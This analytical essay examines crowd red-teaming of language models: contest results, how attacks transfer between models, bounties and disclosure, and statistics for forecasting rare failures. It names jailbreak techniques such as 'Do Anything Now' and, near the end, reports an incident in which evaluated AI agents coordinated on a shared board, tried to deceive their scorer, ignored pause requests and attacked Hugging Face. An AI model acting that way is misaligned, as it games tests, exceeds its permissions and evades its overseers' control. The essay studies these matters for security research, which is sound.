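| Developer | Share of attempts that succeeded in the agent challenge |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.61%, or 1.47% with extended thinking; Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.85%; Claude 3.5 Haiku 2.44% |
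| OpenAI | GPT-4o 2.41%; o3 2.50%; o1 2.56%; GPT-4.5 2.58%; o3-mini 4.23%, or 4.75% with high reasoning effort |
| Cohere | Command R 3.72% |
| xAI | Grok 2 4.15% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B 5.89%; Llama 3.3 70B 6.49% |
| Mistral | Pixtral Large 6.23% |
| Seven models that Gray Swan did not identify | 2.99% to 4.64% |

In the injection competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates for two smaller Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were 1.0% and 1.3%. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main waves and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used ordinary tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer through its screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

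More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's attack success rate and its score on a test of difficult science questions, and that relationship could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. The developer and its training methods seem to matter more than capability.

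Participants chose which models to attack, which could distort comparisons between them. The organisers hid the models' names to discourage people from targeting a famous one. In the injection competition, each participant saw a different set of made-up names, and the model selected by default was effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and those with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates.

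A separate contest shows why small differences should be treated with caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) invited over 500 people to attack models with and without various defences, and did not tell them whether a defence was present. On one task, 12.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode with no defence, and 32.5% succeeded when a filter was checking for attacks. The rate was probably higher because different people attacked the two versions, or because the same people had learned something in between. The filter itself is unlikely to have made the model easier to hijack.

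This probably doesn't explain the seventeenfold gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it could easily explain the difference between 1.0% and 1.3%.

These rates do not measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants in the injection competition could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the organisers asked developers to switch off any filters around their models. A real attacker would usually know less and face more defences. However, participants could plant only one piece of text per attempt and could not respond to the agent's reply within the same conversation.

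### A few people with most of the successes

The 50 most active participants in the injection competition, about 11% of the total, made roughly 88% of the attempts and had roughly 88% of the successes. Finds in HackerOne's bounties were similarly concentrated.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence, but the figures are at least as much evidence of effort. On average, the top 50 made about 4,800 attempts each and the others about 80, a ratio of 60 to 1. The ratio for successes is the same, about 150 to 2.5. If the top 50 had been much more skilled, they should have had a larger share of the successes than of the attempts. But they may have chosen harder targets, which would hide some of their skill, and the 50 people with the most attempts may not be the 50 with the most successes.

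In the agent challenge, the top ten participants together had 8,955 unique breaks. They made up about 0.5% of participants but had at least 14% of all successes. A unique break is presumably one scenario broken on one model, counted once per participant even if they repeat it.

Five of the ten tied for first place with 924 each, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were at most 968 combinations. Since 924 is 21 times 44, the five probably tied because they had broken everything that counted. If so, each of them did as well by this measure as the whole crowd of almost 2,000 combined. The others could still have found different ways of breaking the same agent, but the leaderboard didn't count those.

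The crowd made more difference in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues. There were 29 combinations of a task, a model and a defence. The best of the participants who attempted all of them succeeded on 75%, and the participants together succeeded on 100%. A crowd may matter more when the target is harder. In the injection competition, no participant broke Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios.

### Attacks that work on other models

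Different companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, though the models don't share an engine as many games do. According to Zou's talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, 15% to 50% of attacks from the agent challenge also worked on other models. The same attacks tended to work on models from the same developer.

Zou, Lin and colleagues also had a stricter judge check the successful attacks, then selected up to five that passed for each model in each scenario. This gave them 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so nearly every combination had yielded at least five. They tested these attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the challenge. One attack per scenario broke the models in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario broke most models in close to 100%.

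Dziemian and colleagues did a similar test with 2,679 attacks from the injection competition. Of the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models.

Their explanation is that an attack has to exploit a fundamental weakness to beat a strong model, and that other models share this weakness. That is plausible, but the way people worked could produce the same pattern. Someone who develops an attack on a weak model, improves it on a middling one and then beats Opus 4.5 with it will have an attack that works on all three. The 44 attacks are also a small sample, and a few people may have written most of them.

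Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had first beaten. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models held up comparatively well, but even their repeat success rate was only somewhere above 50%. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse an input one time and comply with it the next. A speedrunner would hesitate to call such an attack an exploit until someone had found a dependable way to set it up, but an attacker who can send it to thousands of agents may not need it to work every time.

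Some attacks needed only a few words changed to work in a new scenario. The researchers found five groups of nearly identical successful attacks. The largest had 63 attacks, all written by one person, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other groups also came from one person each, and the remaining group came from nine people.

Participants clearly reused their own finds, but there is little evidence that they reused each other's, and neither study traces who learned what from whom. The nine people may have copied one another, or they may all have known the same published technique. The prizes gave participants a reason to keep good methods private. The nearest thing to evidence of shared learning is the result for OpenAI's o3, which joined the agent challenge late. Zou, Lin and colleagues think the late entry may have inflated its 2.50% rate, presumably because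 its attackers had already practised on other models for weeks.

### Do the successes slow down?

Reports to bug bounties tail off after launch, but in the injection competition the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. For several models it rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone discovered an effective attack and began to reuse it.

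A straight line is consistent with the arithmetic of rare faults, which predicts a slowdown only in *new* finds. Nobody was patching the models, so an attack that worked in the first week still worked in the second. To see whether discovery was slowing, the researchers would need to count new kinds of attack. They sorted the attempts into 27 broad strategies, but even the rarest had more than 1,000 attempts, and a Good-Turing estimate needs strategies that were seen only once.

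The studies also don't report successes per day, so they can't show whether there was an early rush. The agent challenge added new scenarios every week and paid for speed, which would have produced several small rushes anyway.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test on a Gray Swan benchmark that gives better evidence of diminishing returns. Against Opus 4.5, the attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts, and 63% with 100.

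If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 over 99% of the time. The real figures are lower because attackers succeeded quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. Each tenfold increase in attempts raised the success rate by about 29 percentage points. This would be expected if weaknesses are spread evenly over orders of magnitude of rarity, but two tenfold increases on one model are far too few to confirm it.

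These figures also show how misleading a success rate per attempt can be. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore reports both the share of attempts that succeeded against the company's new model, Beam, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Gray Swan's automated attacker had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Outside biology and chemistry, few of its attempts succeeded, but at least one did in most scenarios.

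### Are models getting harder to break?

Gray Swan published the results of the injection competition in March 2026, and Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat it regularly with new scenarios and newer models. According to the Beam report, rounds took place in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then in April, June, July and August. New scenarios matter because developers receive the attacks on their own models after each contest and can train against them. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, similarly wrote in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests need to keep changing because attackers do.

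The lowest attack success rate for any model was 1.47% in the agent challenge and 0.5% in the injection competition. Part of that drop may reflect more robust models, but the injection competition used different scenarios and mostly also required concealment, which made success harder. The average rate across all models barely changed.

Comparisons on the same test are more useful. Dziemian and colleagues tried their 2,679 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. 45% worked on the older model and 16% on the newer one. The older model was at a disadvantage because 344 of the attacks had already worked on it in the competition. Even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the remaining attacks also worked on it, at least twice the share of those attacks that worked on Gemini 3 Pro.

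Anthropic's models also improved during 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that after 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5, which came from a different test. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a fair sample of all possible ones, attackers could still succeed in up to about 2% of the rest.

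OpenAI's figures are not yet enough to show a trend. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's own tests measured success rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that an agent reads. VentureBeat compared what developers publish and found that Anthropic gave injection results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

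A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of safety. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could adapt to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Part of the improvement in newer models could likewise come from exposure to old attacks, and only a new round in which people try new attacks can show how much.

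Automated attackers have improved relative to people. In the comparison by Nasr and colleagues, the human crowd succeeded on all 29 combinations, and an automated search succeeded on 69% of them. OpenAI has since reported that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of a set of injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%.

Gray Swan's latest contest is closer to real use. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported on 20 October that the company's relaunched contest site, the Arena, would offer $300,000 in prizes. The Beam report describes a three-week public bounty, co-sponsored by several developers, for prompt injections against production agents, which include the software that customers use around a model. The bounty was still running when Reflection wrote the report in November, so the report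 has no results.

### Opening the search to the public

Gray Swan's contests attract people who already enjoy attacking models. Governments have also tried recruiting more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024, which tested models that are now old. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations, helped run all three.

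The largest public competition in the United States was part of a NIST pilot called Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers. In September and October, participants tried to make three language models give harmful advice about food, invent facts about travel, or reveal the endings of films and TV programmes.

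The 30 highest scorers then qualified for an exercise at a security conference in October, where they worked in two teams on office software from four companies. They came from a wide range of backgrounds and disciplines, which suggests that people don't need to be security specialists to do well, although the organisers had recruited widely.

Singapore's media and technology regulator ran a challenge, partly in person and partly online, in which participants from nine countries looked for cultural bias in AI models, each working in their own language. The case for including non-specialists is strongest in this kind of search, because people have to recognise a failure before they can report it. An English-speaking security expert may get a model to repeat an insulting stereotype in another language without knowing the attack worked. The organisers say the exercise produced useful data for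 new tests of models.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that companies' red teams are too uniform and rely too much on the companies' own definitions of harm. They may well be right, but they don't report any failure that the public found and specialists had missed. To show that the public finds failures specialists miss, somebody would have to give both groups the same models and the same number of hours, then compare the kinds of failure they found. None of the three exercises had a group of specialists for comparison.

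### Bounties from the developers

Some companies pay outsiders directly for finding security flaws. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, about as much as the whole prize fund of the agent challenge. But the size of a reward is not a test result, and a reward for security flaws reveals little about how well a model refuses harmful requests.

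Anyone judging a company's safeguards from a bounty would want to know how many people took part, how many hours they spent, and how long it took someone to find a full break, meaning an attack that works across the whole range of forbidden requests. Companies more often publish only the hours. Reflection paid two firms for 1,500 hours of red-teaming on Beam across 13 kinds of harm, an average of about 115 hours each. It used the failures from earlier rounds to train the model further, but did not report how many people did the work or how soon they first succeeded.

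The time to a first break would be more informative than a count of successes. If testers break a model within an hour, a determined attacker probably can too, whatever the success rate per attempt. If skilled testers try different approaches for 1,000 hours without success, the developer gets some idea of how much effort a break requires.

A failure to break a model is hard to interpret without such details. Willison (2026) discusses a small public challenge in June in which all of about 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. If those attempts were a random sample of what attackers might try, the true success rate would very probably be below one in 2,000. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent wherever an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

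## Where games and deployed models differ

A crowd learns more from failed attempts on a game than from failed attempts on a model. If players try 6,000 times to get through a wall in *Super Mario 64* and fail, the result will still hold in ten years, because the wall won't change. The 6,000 prompt injections that failed in June 2026 show how one agent behaved that month, and its developer may have changed the model since.

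The table compares a game on a cartridge with a model that people can reach only through its developer's service.

| | Game | Deployed model | Effect on a crowd attacking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | None after release | At any time, without notice | Weaker, because finds go out of date |
| Outcomes | The same inputs nearly always give the same result | The same text may fail once and work the next time | Weaker at confirming a find, stronger at using it |
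| Success check | Mario passes the door | Somebody judges whether the answer is harmful | Weaker |
| Access | A private copy | An account that the developer can log and close | Weaker, unless the model is open-weight |
| Cause | A particular step in the program | No single faulty line | Weaker at explaining a find, but the developer has more trouble removing it |
| Publication | Harms nobody | Can help criminals | Weaker, because people share less |
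| Skill needed | Often months of practice | Sometimes only copying and pasting | Stronger |

### A target that changes

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a technique that bypassed them and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

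Nintendo took about as long to issue its first fixes for the *Ocarina of Time* remake, but runners could delay the update and keep playing the old version, an option Fable 5's users did not have. Developers also change their safeguards without such a crisis. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier within weeks, mainly to let more harmless questions through. OpenAI moved its bounty for biological risks from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, setting a date after which only the newer model would count.

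These changes hinder a crowd most when it is refining old finds. dragonbane0's idea for getting past the *Wind Waker* barrier still worked three years later, when its missing piece was found. A half-finished idea about a chat model may concern a version that nobody can use any more. The changes protect a model less against new finds, because each change gives searchers something new to test.

### When an attack works 2% of the time

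Players can replay a list of inputs in an emulator and expect the same result, with rare exceptions such as the *Super Mario Bros.* exploit that depends on how a console powers on. A chat model's answers to the same prompt, however, vary from one try to the next.

Suppose an attack works 2% of the time and each try is independent. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. If two testers each try it 50 times, there is a 46% chance that one of them sees it work and the other doesn't. A tester needs 149 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

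"Reproducible" therefore has to mean that a second tester, using the same version and settings, gets a similar success rate over enough tries, not that the attack works every time. OpenAI's public safety bounty is much stricter, requiring a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). That makes reports easier to check, but it excludes an attack that works 2% of the time, which would still succeed about 200 times if a criminal sent it to 10,000 agents.

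Random outcomes also make it harder to tell whether the developer has patched an attack. If the attack that works 2% of the time fails 50 times today, the developer may have blocked it, but 50 failures in a row would happen 36% of the time even without a patch.

The 64% figure is correct only if the attack is equally likely to work on every target. If it works 4% of the time on half of them and never on the rest, the average is still 2%, but 50 tries will succeed at least once on only about 44% of targets.

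Researchers sometimes compare success rates that come from very different numbers of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a study in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 tries at each, and an older one succeeded on 31% with a single try at each. Even an attack that works on only 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

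Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. In an earlier comparison, 31% of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, an old Meta model, counted as successes when each was made once without a jailbreak. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that comparison reached 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues made each request 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of a jailbreak method's apparent success may come from having many tries.

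Testing each prompt once is unreliable too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single try put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category. The rate at which answers flipped between refusing and complying was 19.4% at a common randomness setting and still 7.8% with the randomness set to zero.

This makes a single recorded success much less useful to a crowd than LuigiSidekick's clip of the *Lost Levels* crash. But once someone has measured an attack's success rate, an attacker can make up for a low rate by trying again, which takes very little effort.

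### Deciding what counts as a break

The most serious dispute over Fable 5 was about how much the Amazon find mattered. CNAS, a Washington think tank, reported in late June in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the find's severity "remains contested". Anthropic had called it a potential narrow jailbreak supported only by verbal evidence, while the administration stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. After reviewing the evidence, Anthropic said that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but others can check it by testing the same models.

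Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with its partners. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires and how easy it is to obtain. On this scale, the same behaviour can become less serious over time, whereas a trick that got Mario through a door in 1996 still works in that game. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021. This would have been severe before anyone else could find the vulnerability, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

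People also disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Ten of the 160 requests put to Llama 2 were about politics, and the original researchers had treated them as violations of companies' policies. Chouldechova and colleagues thought answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. They judged seven borderline and two fine.

Automatic judges add their own errors, which matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed. A judge that correctly flags 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 3% of the failures will report 18 real successes and about 29 false ones. The measured success rate will be 4.7% instead of 2%, and a searcher who builds on a reported success will usually be building on a false one. A second check is therefore worthwhile. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of Fable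 5 and Opus 4.8 with hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, had every apparent success judged again.

A judge can also make one model look safer than another when they are equally safe. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

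### Private copies and logged accounts

Someone attacking a chat model leaves records that the developer can later search for patterns of misuse, whereas eien86 looked for exploits in *Prince of Persia* on his own copy. The developer can also close the attacker's account. Honest outsiders may avoid attacks that could lose them an account they need for work, so the developer may learn less from them.

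Users can sometimes evade bans. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of ways to evade suspensions and bans, presumably because the company expects some people to look for them. Skilled testers with permission can also work quickly without a private copy of the model. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours in April 2026 to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests.

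Open-weight models are the exception, and a crowd attacking one has almost all the advantages of glitch hunters. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download it and run it privately. A searcher can then fix the randomness to repeat an answer exactly, or inspect the model's internal calculations much as a speedrunner uses a memory viewer. The developer can't see these attempts or patch copies already downloaded.

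People can also practice on an open-weight model before attacking a closed one, since some attacks in the public competitions worked on several models. How well this works is uncertain, because the closed model may have classifiers that the open-weight model lacks.

### No faulty line to correct

In *Super Mario 64*, Mario can race a turtle called Koopa the Quick to a flagpole. Forward and colleagues describe how players win in zero seconds. Coming near the turtle triggers the race, but if Mario is in the air, the clock doesn't start until he lands. Players fire him from one cannon to the next so that he first lands at the flagpole. A programmer could fix this by checking again, when Mario lands, whether the race should still begin.

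A model has no equivalent step. Training teaches it approximately which requests to answer and which to refuse, and CNAS points out that no model gets this right in every case. Anthropic says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

Fixing Koopa's race would inconvenience only speedrunners, but when developers move the boundary between the requests a model blocks and those it allows, they also affect harmless requests. Fable 5's new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging questions than the old one. Anthropic had already chosen to block many probably innocent requests, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would reach only harmless material.

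This makes it harder for a crowd to reason about an exploit it has found. Once players understood the *Lost Levels* crash, they could name another game where it should work, whereas people attacking models mostly have to try an attack to learn whether it works. The developer can likewise measure how often a new classifier stops a known technique, but it can't inspect a corrected line of code and conclude that the cause is gone. People who keep varying an old attack therefore have a reasonable chance of getting it to work again.

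### Publishing and pasting

Glitch hunters can post everything they find because a glitch that makes Link levitate harms nobody, but publishing a jailbreak makes it more dangerous. Anthropic's draft scale gives a technique the highest score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. OpenAI requires testers in its biology bounty to sign non-disclosure agreements. This confidentiality prevents the open sharing that let 100th_Coin hear about somebody else's problem and solve it.

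Security researchers have a partial solution for ordinary software. They report a vulnerability privately and publish the details after it is fixed. Anthropic notes that the security community has long believed such responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks because a developer may never be able to say it has fixed the cause.

Jailbreaks can also spread to people with no skill. "Do Anything Now", a jailbreak from the early days of ChatGPT, was a block of text that users could add to almost any request, so once one person had discovered it, anyone could copy and paste it. By contrast, the runner SethBling finished *Super Mario World* in about 45 seconds by jumping and throwing shells until several objects were in the right places to the pixel. Most people who watched the video couldn't repeat it without a lot of practice.

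Newer attacks often need skilled prompting and many retries, which lowers their score on Anthropic's scale. Developers also benefit when people share the text of an attack, because they can test the exact wording and train against it. An attacker who wants a technique to keep working therefore has a reason to keep it off public forums.

### When the searchers are AI agents

AI agents can copy any text perfectly and don't need months of practice, so a crowd of them might share what they find better than people do. Some evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given fault in a program. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, posted over 70,000 messages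 and files to a shared message board in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Most of the discussion was about tasks that may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of a group of 198 tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got their answers, so they spent days trying to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so this work didn't raise their scores.

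The agents divided up the work, and one of them gave out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information. People competing for a prize have little reason to do that. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

The group also had some of the weaknesses of human crowds. OpenAI describes agents that blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. Derex and Boyd saw a similar rush towards one approach among students who could see everything the others had made.

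About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so they varied much less than 1,200 people would. Their shared mistake about the scorer may not have come from this lack of variety, because the agents couldn't see their scores, and people who had read the same description could have made the same mistake.

The incident shows that a crowd of AI agents can form without anyone organising it and can recover after losing its communication channel. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, which wiped an earlier message board, and the agents had a new one by 8 July. Nobody ran the same agents in isolation, so it's unclear how much faster they worked together than they would have apart. METR found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI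 agents, which made errors, to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts.

The incident is also poor evidence about jailbreaks. The agents attacked ordinary computer systems, where a command either works or fails, and did not have to persuade another model to break its rules. The attack on Hugging Face was not red-teaming either, because the company had not consented to it.

Watching every attempt helps a developer stop an attacking crowd only if somebody understands the alerts and acts on them. Logs did little to stop this crowd at first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face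 disclosed it.

### Old games and known tricks

Security professionals like to compare speedrunners with hackers. *SpeedRunners*, a 2024 talk at BSides Cape Town, called speedrunners "The Hackers of the Gaming World". One objection is that most speedrunners only practise tricks that other people found, in old games that have no modern defences.

Most runners mainly repeat known tricks, so the right comparison is with the much smaller group of glitch hunters. Ordinary players such as LuigiSidekick still matter, because they trigger glitches by accident, which the experts can then explain. Attacks on models are similarly uneven. A small share of the participants in the injection competition made most of the attempts.

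The point about old software is stronger. Forward and colleagues note that early consoles had so little memory that programmers relied on unusual techniques known to cause bugs. In *The Lost Levels*, the processor ran ordinary data as if it were instructions, which modern systems usually prevent. The exploit for libcue had to get past several such protections. A fault in current software therefore leads to full control of a machine less easily than game histories suggest.

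Games are a better guide to how people first find unintended behaviour. The *Ocarina of Time* remake was new software on a new console, and players were launching Link into the air within days. They didn't need control of the console, just as someone who jailbreaks a model doesn't need control of the developer's servers.

Online multiplayer games would be a closer match for a deployed model than either version of *Ocarina of Time*. Their developers can change the game at any time and ban accounts, and an exploit can spoil the game for other people. Players who find an exploit have good reasons to keep it secret, which makes the history of exploit-hunting in these games much harder to study.

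## What this implies for red-teaming a deployed model

A red team can't hold as many conversations with a model as its users will. Users of a popular model may hold a billion conversations within days or weeks, while 100,000 would be a large test. The developer has to choose those 100,000 well and then use them to infer how the model will behave in the rest.

### A hundred thousand tests and a billion conversations

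Suppose a model has some rare failure that is equally likely in every conversation, whether in the test or in real use.

| The failure happens once in | Chance that 100,000 tests miss it | Expected failures in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 conversations | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 90% | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 99% | 100 |
| 100 million | 99.9% | 10 |

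If the test finds nothing, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 30,000 failures.

The right size for a test depends on how many failures the developer could tolerate. A thousand rude answers in a billion conversations may be acceptable, but a thousand usable sets of instructions for a weapon would not be. To be 95% confident that a model fails no more than ten times in a billion conversations, a developer needs about 300 million tests without a failure, which is too many to run by hand. Red-teamers instead choose conversations that are likely to go wrong, so their success rate doesn't show how often ordinary conversations fail.

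### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn more from a small test. A prompt that doesn't produce a harmful answer on one try may produce it on a later one, so the paper estimates the probability of that answer for each test prompt. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the probability for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

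They first convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p). They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of prompts that score higher) ≈ a × score + b

Extending the line gives the score that only, say, one prompt in a million would exceed. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, justifies this extrapolation.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries (10^−4), and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000 tries (10^−3). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If this trend holds, it shrinks by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then produce a harmful answer 0.6% of the time (10^−2.25), the worst of 100,000 about 2%, and the worst of a billion about 29%. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once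 would probably have seen no harmful answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using 100,000 machine-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The prompts asked for instructions to make the substance. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test sizes, forecasts for the single worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

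They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without sampling thousands of answers. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is six. The test prompts and the later ones came from the same source, and the simulated attackers, unlike real ones, didn't adapt to the model.

A later test on prompts from real users went worse. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

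Part of their explanation is that a small test can miss a whole kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million is of an especially dangerous kind, ten billion real prompts will include about a hundred of them, but a million test prompts will probably include none, and the line will then describe only the ordinary prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and especially strong attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Their training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking the model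 with measurements that the training never used. They have tried the method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Many tries at the same request

An attacker can also repeat one request until it works. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models without a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries.

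Some of that increase may come from the automatic judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer for 63% of requests after 10,000 tries each, even if the model never fails. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) leaves open how many of the extra successes in its experiments were incoherent answers that passed the judge.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure these small probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original model takes. They alter the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and then correct for how much more likely that version was to give each answer. The method requires the model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

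*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of a few tries to forecast the results of many. It assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of requests that remain unbroken after N tries falls as N^−α, where α depends on the model, the attack and the requests. If 60% remain unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 24% should remain unbroken after 1,000 (60% × 0.1^0.4). When the paper used 100 tries to forecast the results of 1,000, its forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

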